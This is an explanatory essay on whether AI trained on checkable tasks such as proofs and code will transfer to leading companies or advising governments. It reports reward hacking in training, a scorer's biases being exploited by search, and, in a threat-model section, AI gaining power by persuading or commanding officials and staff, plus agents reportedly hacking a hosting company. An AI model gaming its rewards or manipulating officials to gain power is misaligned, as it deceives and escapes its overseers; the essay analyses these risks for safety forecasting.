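# Can AI systems that excel at checkable tasks lead companies or advise governments?

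## What is being asked, and why it matters for catastrophic risk

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from huge collections of human writing and are then trained further to improve their answers. Since late 2024 they have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether the same systems will become good at leading a company or advising a government, where decisions take a long time to show results and people argue over what those results mean. The answer affects how soon AI could take over most jobs. It also matters for catastrophic risk, because many accounts of how AI systems could gain power over people assume that the systems can run organisations and win over officials.

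When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program accepts or rejects it, often within minutes. After a rejection the model can try again, thousands of times if somebody pays for the computing. By contrast, a chief executive deciding whether to launch a product has to put it on the market to find out whether it is the right one, an example the consultancy BCG uses in an article for company leaders. Sales figures then arrive over months, and they reflect the advertising, the economy and the competition as well as the decision. If the product fails, its defenders can blame the execution, and if the executive cancels the launch, nobody learns what the sales would have been.

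### From proofs to policy advice

A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. An open-ended role is a continuing job with no agreed answer key, whose results come late and depend on other people. Most paid work falls between the two. Where it falls depends on how soon feedback comes, how much luck and outside events blur the link between good work and a good result, how many attempts are possible, and whether people agree on what counts as success.

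These properties overlap with lists by two AI researchers. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, asks whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is, whether checking takes seconds, whether many solutions can be checked at once, whether the check tracks quality closely, and whether it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asks in effect whether an AI system can practise the work by starting afresh, making a great many attempts, and getting an automatic score for each. Five kinds of work compare roughly as follows on these properties.

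| Work | Feedback comes | Noise | Attempts | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | In seconds or minutes | Almost none | Practically unlimited | Nearly complete |
| Software feature | In minutes from tests, in weeks from users | Low where tests are thorough | Very many before release | High on whether it runs, lower on whether the design is good |
| Legal brief | In months, when a court rules | High: the facts and the judge matter too | One filing, many drafts | Partial: lawyers share standards and still differ |
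| Company strategy | In years | Very high | A handful in a career | Partial: profit is measurable, but owners differ over risk and patience |
| Policy recommendation | In years, or never | Very high | Usually one | Low: parties want different things from the policy |

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A chemist asks whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance, and somebody has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must obey a list of constraints has no single right version, but a reader can quickly see whether it obeys them. Toner concludes that the poem suits this kind of training better than the chemistry does.

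The damage a mistake can do matters too. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses this to explain why AI research assistants, which only write reports, have worked better than AI shopping assistants, which spend money. Serious mistakes also limit the number of attempts. A company could in theory try ten strategies one after another, but the second might bankrupt it.

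Work can become easier to check. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance makes every later check easy. Better models can have a similar effect. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks may look uncheckable now for the same reason. But this can hardly be the only reason company strategy is hard to check, since a company with a better model would still have to wait for next year's sales results.

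### How training on checkable answers works

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the de facto new major stage of training in 2025. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the code against tests. The training software then adjusts the model to make answers like those that passed more likely and answers like those that failed less likely.

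*Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on its openly documented models, introduced the name. The reward is a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise, minus in either case a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started. The training set had about 30,000 problems, half of them mathematics and half instructions with checkable conditions, such as a required length.

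The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far the method could go. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describe drawing 16 answers to each question and scoring each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how hard the training pushes towards or away from it. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, each correct answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. So the method needs both a checker and a model that sometimes succeeds. With both, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school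 students. Fixed rules set the rewards in that run, with no human grader.

For writing, general advice and most conversation there is no such checker, so developers have used a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. DeepSeek saved human labour by having one of its earlier models judge the pairs, about 66,000 of them. Either way, the score predicts what a judge would prefer, and a model in training can learn to raise its score without getting better at the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use reward models in its mathematics and code training for that reason, and in the last stage of training R1 it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

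A more recent attempt to grade work that no program can check uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of the good features an answer has and the bad features it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. A rubric for a legal memo might give 3 points for finding the controlling precedent, 2 for stating the other side's argument, and 5 for not inventing a case. A memo that finds the precedent, ignores the other side and invents nothing would score (3 + 0 + 5) / 10, or 0.8. This is far more informative than a single overall mark, but the score is based only on reading the memo and doesn't reflect whether the client wins in court.

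### Toner's two questions

In an April 2025 article, Toner reduced the outlook for AI progress to two questions. In which areas besides mathematics and coding can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how much will gains in the automatically graded areas carry over to other work? She thought at least one of the answers had to be quite favourable for AI to keep advancing rapidly.

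She expected companies to try language models as judges almost everywhere, with no guarantee that the judges' opinions would track what matters. She points out that judging can be easier than doing, since managers often assess work they could not have done themselves. Rubrics, the main development since she wrote, have widened the range of tasks developers can train on, but they have not removed her worry. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, finds that standard RLVR fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can establish whether the answer is correct, and it presents rubrics as the way around this. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback of this approach as a strong dependence on the quality of the judge.

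Toner already saw some signs of spillover. Models trained mostly on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes, back up and break a problem into parts, and those habits ought to help with almost anything. Controlled training studies can measure how much they help. She guessed that automatic grading would reach a few more areas, a small share of what people want from AI. Spillover would then make small hand-made training sets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area, enough for most of the rest. She left open how broad an area could be. The skills of a chief executive are not far away if one such set can teach a model to "manage an online business", but they are if developers need separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting.

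Learning from human text tends towards human-level performance, as Toner notes, while training against an automatic check isn't limited to that level. A model that learned business strategy mostly by imitation might therefore become no better at it than an ordinary executive, even if it surpassed every living mathematician at mathematics.

### Tasks, roles and authority

AI systems are already very strong at checkable tasks. Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. The best systems often completed software tasks that would take 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks hard enough to find their limit. The length of the tasks that systems could finish had been doubling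 about every four months since the middle of 2024. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model was general-purpose, had no special training in mathematics and used no mathematical software. Anthropic reports that, by its own count, its model Claude writes 80% of the code the company adopts.

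These results are about tasks, mostly cleanly specified ones. People arguing about AI leaders and advisers often conflate three questions that need separate evidence: whether AI can do the job's component tasks, whether it can do the whole job unaided, and whether people would let it.

The case for AI on component tasks is already good, and it extends well beyond code. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer work from 44 professions. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human's answer over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, and a human panel might well be less generous, but a shift that large is hard to explain by the graders alone.

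A role involves more than completing a set of tasks. Someone has to notice which tasks need doing, drop those that no longer matter and deal with the consequences of earlier choices. In software engineering, according to BCG, AI speeds up writing and testing code but does not yet take on judgement about the whole system, trade-offs between stakeholders or accountability for the outcome. AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark that is closer to a real job, sets about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of untidy files and competing demands. The same Fable model that did so well on GDPval completed everything in a task about 3% of the time. Plenty of human managers would also miss some item in a month's work, so this is weak evidence of how far AI is from being able to do the job. But it does show that scores on separate tasks are a poor guide to performance on the whole.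 In a talk published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that AI can already build a relationship with one person through text, but she expects it to take longer to match an experienced executive at managing a video call full of people with different interests.

Whether an AI system is allowed to lead a company or advise a government depends on law, liability and trust. A board could refuse to appoint a system that would do the job well, or give real decisions to one that does it badly. AI can also gain influence without being appointed. Toner suggests that people may stay in positions of power for a long time while taking more and more of their advice from AI. An AI adviser that a minister consults every morning has a kind of power even if only the minister has the legal authority to make the decisions.

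### Why threat models depend on the answer

Many threat models of AI takeover, which are step-by-step accounts of how it could happen, include a step where people have to cooperate. For example, an official might approve a deployment or drop an investigation, or a company's staff might follow software's instructions to keep the servers running and pay the bills. A system without a body needs people to do many things for it, so it has to persuade, hire or command them, which are open-ended tasks rather than checkable ones.

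If training on mathematics and code also produces boardroom skills, the danger could arrive with little notice. A developer trying to build a better programmer might also end up with a capable strategist and negotiator, and scores on programming tests would not reveal it. If the skills do not carry over, the most worrying routes to catastrophe run through checkable work, such as breaking into computers, where an intrusion either succeeds or fails. Soon after Wiblin's episode was recorded, OpenAI's agents (AI models that take actions through tools over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether a catastrophe requires boardroom skills is therefore a separate question from whether AI will have them.

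Scenarios in which AI research speeds itself up also depend on the answer. Wiblin stresses that coding is only one part of that research and takes up a shrinking share of staff time at AI companies. The rest includes long, messy work, where AI could lag many years behind its coding ability. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, people who want AI to help with defensive work, such as safety research or protection against biological attack, should push those uses forward now, because AI may otherwise be slow to learn them.

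An AI system could also be dangerous without any hidden strategic talent. Officials who have seen it solve famous mathematical problems may trust its advice on a trade dispute or a military crisis, even though nobody has shown that it is good at these tasks and the first clear sign of a mistake could come years later.

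## The case that skill in checkable work will carry over

AI systems that excel at checkable tasks may also deserve trust as leaders or advisers. Some researchers expect practice on hard checkable problems to build abilities that leaders also need. Others think developers will find ways to grade open-ended work directly, or that AI systems doing AI research will discover how to learn from very little feedback. Another argument is by analogy with humans, since more intelligent people tend to do somewhat better at almost every job. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

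### Practice on hard problems

The habits Toner saw in models trained on mathematics and code would also be useful to a chief executive. So would the ability to trace effects to their causes, which a model practises whenever it repairs a large program. If training strengthens those habits in general, some of the benefit should carry over to running a company.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compared today's reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text did little to improve its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of the web and began doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the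 pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, and he expects this breadth to produce general skill.

He told Patel that substantial generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already happening. His company sells these models, so the claim needs outside tests, but he was fairly exact about his doubts. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". About half of the remaining 10% covers shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half is his one "fundamental" uncertainty, which is about tasks nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery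 like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Even if progress on these tasks is poor, he expected many skills to carry over and some to fall short. He expected AI to succeed at coding from start to finish within one or two years.

Patel objected that people get good at both kinds of task, so Amodei's need to separate them suggests that the models don't generalise the way people do. He also raised an objection based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned as humans do would not need custom-built practice environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing, yet AI companies spend heavily on them. Amodei replied that his company doesn't build environments to cover every skill, just as nobody collected web text to cover every sentence. It wants enough variety for general ability to appear. If he is right, companies should spend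 less on teaching each new kind of task than they did on the last, and should eventually stop buying environments for skills like PowerPoint.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described two extremes for how a superhuman skill might sit inside a model, using the example of writing CUDA kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. At one extreme the skill is bolted on, so the kernels are superb but the part of the AI that writes them is in effect a separate, weak AI that cannot draw deeply on what the rest of the system knows. At the other extreme the skill is integrated, and the AI writes superb kernels by combining general reasoning, knowledge of chips and some clever strategies that it can also use elsewhere.

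| Test | Bolted-on skill | Integrated skill |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the skill into a small, weak model | Works | Fails, unless the small model becomes generally capable too |
| Give that small model to a person as a tool | The person does nearly as well as the AI, less conveniently | The person falls well short of the AI |
| Teach the AI a very different field | Takes about as much training as before | Takes very little |

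If a model is brilliant at mathematics and that skill is integrated, a little business experience might be enough to make it good at running a company. In 2025 Greenblatt thought most of the leading models' skills were much closer to the bolted-on extreme, especially those developers had trained hardest. He expected integration to improve as models became more capable, and to be far along by the time AI could do virtually all human cognitive work. It might still lag behind human integration, but AI could make up for that with speed, broad knowledge and the ability to run many copies of a model trained once.

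He sounded more impressed in August 2026, when he debated the subject in Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He did not see the current models as savants. He described AI that is extraordinary where feedback is quick and decent at the rest of research, and said models could already match mediocre human researchers in machine learning. This is some evidence of integration, although machine learning research is much closer to programming than running a company is.

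### Grading the open-ended work itself

Whether skill carries over from checkable work matters less if developers can train models on leadership directly. They can already use rubrics to grade a strategy memo, though controlled studies may find that the resulting skill doesn't extend far. Simulated companies go further, because a model can run one for ten simulated years in an afternoon and start again if it goes bankrupt. Real businesses also produce data that developers could use for training, such as sales, delivery times and the share of customers who come back.

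Noise is less of an obstacle to this than it first appears. Suppose a good decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), telling it from a neutral decision takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

trials of each option. No executive gets 1,560 attempts at a merger. A simulator can supply them overnight, and a large online shop can get them in a day by showing two versions of a page to different customers. Reinforcement learning averages over many attempts in any case, so a noisy score is usable if there are enough of them.

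Greenblatt's explanation of why AI does well on easily checked software tasks fits this argument. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI can write its own tests and then spend huge amounts of time improving its work against them. In principle, a model could do the same for a warehouse or a customer service department by first building a decent measure of performance and then working to improve performance by that measure.

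This case is stronger because tasks are hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* lists several of them, and one reader of the piece expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. Part of a chief executive's job is hard to grade only because trials take money and time, and developers with billions of dollars can pay for many trials. Money helps much less where owners disagree about what the company is for.

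However, a score is useful only as far as it matches the real result. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to verify. A simulator gives results sooner, but its programmer has already decided how customers will react to a price rise, so a model trained in it may learn the programmer's assumptions instead of how customers behave. Redwood's account of software also assumes that good tests are fairly easy to write and run, and that their results show what needs fixing. These conditions often don't hold elsewhere. An adviser in a trade dispute has no such tests, because the other government reacts only once and its reasons may never become public.

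Defenders can answer that no single simulator has to be right. If developers train a model in hundreds of simulated markets with conflicting assumptions, tricks that exploit one programmer's mistakes will fail in the others, and habits such as keeping cash in reserve will survive. Human managers also learn from crude substitutes, such as business school cases and quarterly accounts. This reply is convincing for pricing, purchasing and scheduling, where real results arrive soon enough to correct the simulators. It is much weaker for decisions to enter a new industry or form a coalition, because the model most needs to learn how particular people will respond, which the simulator's makers don't know either.

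### AI that improves how AI learns

A third way skill could carry over is through AI research, which is unusually easy to check. Greenblatt described to Patel how a developer could give a model eight high-end chips and have it train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. The result is a number, and progress towards it can be measured along the way, which is often not possible in mathematics. Separate improvements also usually add up. A developer could set hundreds of such exercises. Greenblatt expects the transfer to full-scale research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

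This bears on leadership because AI researchers could work on the problem of learning from sparse feedback. Patel suggested an exercise in which a model has to build, by any method, another model that gets better at a video game the more it plays. A program can score the result, so a laboratory might use entirely checkable work to develop the ability to learn a lot from a few experiences, which open-ended roles require.

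*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows this route to superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Its co-author Eli Lifland explained the reasoning to Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team began writing in 2024, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that the main thing missing was training on such tasks. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and fully automates coding in early 2027. Better AI then does better research, which produces better AI, leading to superintelligence within about a year. No one in the scenario trains a model to lead companies, so the superintelligence has that skill only because the definition includes it.

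Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Sceptics usually say that a shortage of computing power would slow the loop. Scott Alexander, another contributor, answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. He attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms.

Greenblatt's timetable is slower. He told Patel that he expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and an AI that beats humans at any job, including one it has to learn as it goes, around 2033. His median guess is that once AI matches the best human researchers, four or five years' worth of progress could happen in one. In April 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about double his previous estimate.

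Laboratories' own figures are less informative than they look. Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but the company's later count was 80%. Both figures are self-reported, and the mismatch suggests that a lot depends on what the company counts. Neither figure measures research. Amodei himself called the share of lines a very weak criterion and said that writing 90% of them is far from doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, which includes setting up computers and testing features. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, have been writing all the final software for decades.

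Patel had attacked the research argument more directly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the algorithm for human-level intelligence, which humans had failed to find for most of a century. In the later debate he added that AI's successes in mathematics had been specific results, such as counterexamples to conjectures, and that no model had produced anything like group theory. Greenblatt answered that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, and that models had begun to produce modest new ideas of the same general sort. He also thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks researchers could probably have got interesting results from training GPT-3 to reason, years before anyone did, if they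 had got enough small technical details right. After the debate, Patel thought the speed-up was plausible.

But faster AI research would still have to produce a good politician. Patel's test was whether the resulting system could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. If an automated laboratory cannot distinguish good political judgement from bad, it cannot identify which of its new training methods improves that judgement, however many it tries. For related reasons, the AI 2027 critics who co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* expect feedback from the real world to limit the pace. The best reply is that the laboratory could improve learning in general, using video games and other tasks it can score, without ever grading politics. That might work, but the product would be an unusually fast learner with no experience of politics,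 and it would still have to spend time among politicians to get any.

### What human intelligence predicts

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research on how well test scores predict performance at work. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. If that figure applied to AI, a system with extraordinary reasoning ability would have a large advantage in almost any role, including chief executive.

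The figure has since come down a long way, because it relied on too large a correction for range restriction. Employers hire people who did well in selection, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and the correlation among employees understates the true one. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021; journal publication 2022) that the usual adjustment was often far too big. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the right adjustment raises the correlation by 67%. When the employer selected people some other way and researchers tested them afterwards, it is generally under 10%. Researchers had applied large adjustments from the first kind of study to all studies, although about 80% were of the second kind.

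The corrected estimate was 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only data from this century and found 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with test scores, so the estimated share has fallen from 26% to 10% and then to about 5%. Some psychologists think the revision goes too far, because it leaves many studies uncorrected. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that structured interviews are the best single predictor, at 0.42, and that measures tied to the particular job generally do better than measures of broad traits. By analogy, the way to find out whether an AI can run a company is to watch it try something close to that job.

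There are better data on chief executives. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used records from Sweden, where the military tested nearly every man at 18. The sample had 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each conscript and scored what economists call noncognitive ability, giving credit for initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

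The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74% of them. Noncognitive ability had a weight of 58% in predicting who became a chief executive, compared with 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. On those weights, a centimetre of height counted for nearly as much as one IQ point. The study measures whom companies appoint, and they may not appoint the people who would do the job best.

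One reason to expect transfer is that the heads of large companies were well above average in cognitive ability, and those with higher scores tended to run larger firms and earn more. Their pay rose almost linearly with their scores. Adams and colleagues found no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap, even when they split the top scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each.

Sceptics can also cite this study. Large-company chief executives scored slightly lower on the intelligence test than doctors, lawyers and engineers. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, and those of them in lower-level management outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. Among the chief executives, the traits accounted for about 9% of the variation in pay and almost none of the variation in how they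 managed. The more intelligent ones had slightly worse operating results, possibly because companies in trouble look for abler bosses. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits look necessary but not sufficient for getting to the top.

Some of this weakness may be range restriction again. Boards have already filtered out most people with low scores, so intelligence could matter a great deal for the job and still explain little about the differences among those who got it. That makes the sceptic's numbers weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that intelligence beyond the human range would keep helping, because nobody in the sample was outside that range. The conscripts who did well at spatial puzzles also had 18 years of experience dealing with other people, which a model trained on proofs lacks.

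The human data also don't show that training on checkable work improves other skills. People who are good at mathematics may be good at business because a general talent helps with both, and making an average manager practise geometry for a year would not give him that talent. Training a model on checkable answers could be like that year of geometry. Building a larger model from more text might be closer to increasing general talent, in which case new models would get better at mathematics and strategy together even if the mathematics training did nothing for strategy. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to train the same starting model with and without the mathematics and compare how well the two versions make business decisions.

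## The case that it will not carry over, or not soon

People who doubt that AI will soon lead companies or advise governments give different reasons, and evidence against one may not refute the others. Some think that a model's skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over much to other tasks. Others expect AI to become far more capable, but think that luck, missing information and the slow pace of real organisations will limit what it can achieve. Some scholars of business strategy think strategy requires a kind of reasoning that no system can learn from data about the past.

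### How much better than trained humans could AI be?

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think that outcomes in many areas depend so much on chance that nobody can predict or control them well, and that humans already do so nearly as well as is possible.

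They argue that tasks differ in headroom, which is how far performance could rise above that of the best humans. Chess had a lot of headroom because it rewards fast calculation. They expect very little in forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or in "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". In both areas, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially those who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

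A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, helps to explain the first prediction. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome $X$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is $p$, and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$E[(q-X)^2] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

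Nobody can remove the first term, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call "irreducible error". Suppose the best possible estimate of a candidate's chance of winning is 70% and a trained human says 60%. The human's expected score is 0.22, and perfect forecasting would lower that only to 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second term, the gap between the forecast and the best possible estimate, is already small for well-trained teams.

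But a small difference in score can be worth a lot. If traders share the human's estimate, a contract that pays $1 when the candidate wins will cost 60 cents. The better forecaster makes an average profit of 10 cents on each contract, a return of about 17%. Companies and governments also compete with rivals, so an AI adviser could be very valuable to them even if it scored only slightly better than a human on a forecasting test.

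Scott Alexander objected that humans did not evolve under pressure to get the best possible Brier score, so there is no particular reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that they meant people forecasting with polls, training and software, not the unaided brain, and that better AI will often improve human forecasts too. They also think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with modest tools can extract almost all the useful information from the data.

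This is a fair answer to Alexander, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the humans can use any AI, no AI can beat them by much, because they can copy its answer. A useful test has to specify in advance which tools the humans can use, and the "simple automated tools" of the original essay are a reasonable standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own interests. They point out that some tests of AI persuasion only asked people whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could get somebody to do something dangerous. But an AI seeking influence would often not need people to act against their own interests. An official who approves a deployment may believe, correctly, that it will help her career, so AI could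 win over many officials even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, gives two further replies. Human ability varies enormously, so AI that only matched the best people could have a huge effect if there were millions of copies. Speed could also make up for ordinary judgement. For example, software might rewrite a candidate's speech on the teleprompter as the audience reacts. The first reply is speculative, since the world may already have enough brilliant scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found. The second seems stronger for running a company, where an AI of average judgement might do better than a brilliant chief executive because it could look at thousands of small decisions that the executive has no time for.

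### What organisations never write down

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have trouble learning how particular organisations work, because "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". A new manager takes months to learn which supplier exaggerates, which engineer's quiet doubts to take seriously, and whom to call before a board meeting. AI systems would have to learn such things through use. For complex tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor write, this learning "may even need to occur separately in different organizations". Privacy rules and trade secrets would make it harder for developers to pool what the systems learn.

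In that case, AI can learn only as fast as people put it to use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, practised chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades, because each new version had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think experiments on people and organisations, including tests of economic policy, face "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" because of their social costs.

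A tool can also do well in tests but fail in use. The health software company Epic built one to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. An AI adviser trained on records of past business decisions could have the same flaw, because those records would contain signs of what the executives already knew.

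Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam results for a similar reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law. Arguing a case well matters more to the profession, but it is much harder to test because lawyers disagree about how best to do it. They make the same argument about programming, and describe AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. That description is now out of date, since by Anthropic's count Claude writes most of the company's code. So the gap between tests and practice can close quickly, at least where a program can check the work.

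According to *Lab vs. Life*, people who expect fast progress might reply that a superhuman programmer could have general executive skills, and so need little feedback in a new field. A simpler reply is that boards already hire chief executives from outside, who have none of the company's tacit knowledge on their first day. AI would then need to be able to learn as much from six months in one company as a person can. It could read every email and meeting transcript, which no executive has time to do, but it would miss conversations that weren't recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will let AI learn from little experience in every setting. Language models can already pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions, but only for a limited set of tasks.

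*Lab vs. Life* suggests that competition might also speed up adoption, if start-ups or lightly regulated countries move first and beat their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and reorganised the work. The comparison is convincing for an old bank or a ministry, but less so for a company founded around AI managers, which has no existing organisation to rebuild.

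### Can anyone make strategy checkable?

Scholars of business strategy have been debating a related question. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), published in *Strategy Science*, collects seven short essays that grew out of a conference panel in Utah in August 2025. The sharpest disagreement was between Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and Teppo Felin of the University of Utah.

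Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make the subject verifiable. In the systems he describes, one AI agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate the competitors and customers. The systems also search through millions of combinations of business model and market. Chess programs won in a similar way, by combining rough estimates of how good each position is with an enormous search.

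Searching through many plans can partly make up for weak judgement. Suppose the true values of possible plans and a system's scores for them both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.32 between them. If the system picks the highest-scoring of a million plans, its choice will on average be about 1.56 standard deviations better than a random plan, which is about as good as picking the best of ten plans with perfect judgement. But this calculation assumes that the scoring errors are random. If the scorer has a consistent weakness, such as overrating confident language, a search through a million plans will find the ones whose scores it inflates.

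Csaszar agrees that the scoring is the bottleneck, and he wants researchers to build three kinds of test. In the first, AI systems would predict how a share price will react to a strategic announcement, or whether a product launch will succeed. In the second, experts would compare AI plans with human ones. The third would measure qualities that boards want in a chief executive, such as causal reasoning and attitude to risk. Predicting product launches is probably the best of these tests, because launches have real results. Share prices reflect what investors think today, and investors are often wrong. Expert ratings have the same problem as reward models, since a system can learn to impress the experts without producing plans that work.

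Felin answers that AI cannot do strategy at all. He asks readers to imagine a language model trained in 1633 on every scientific text available. If asked about Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, it would have called the idea delusional, because that was the view in most of the texts. Felin argues that strategy depends on a theory of what will cause what, held by a particular firm and often rejected by others. For example, a founder might believe that strangers will pay to sleep in each other's homes if a website makes them trust one another, but AI could not learn this from sales data, because none exist until someone tries it.

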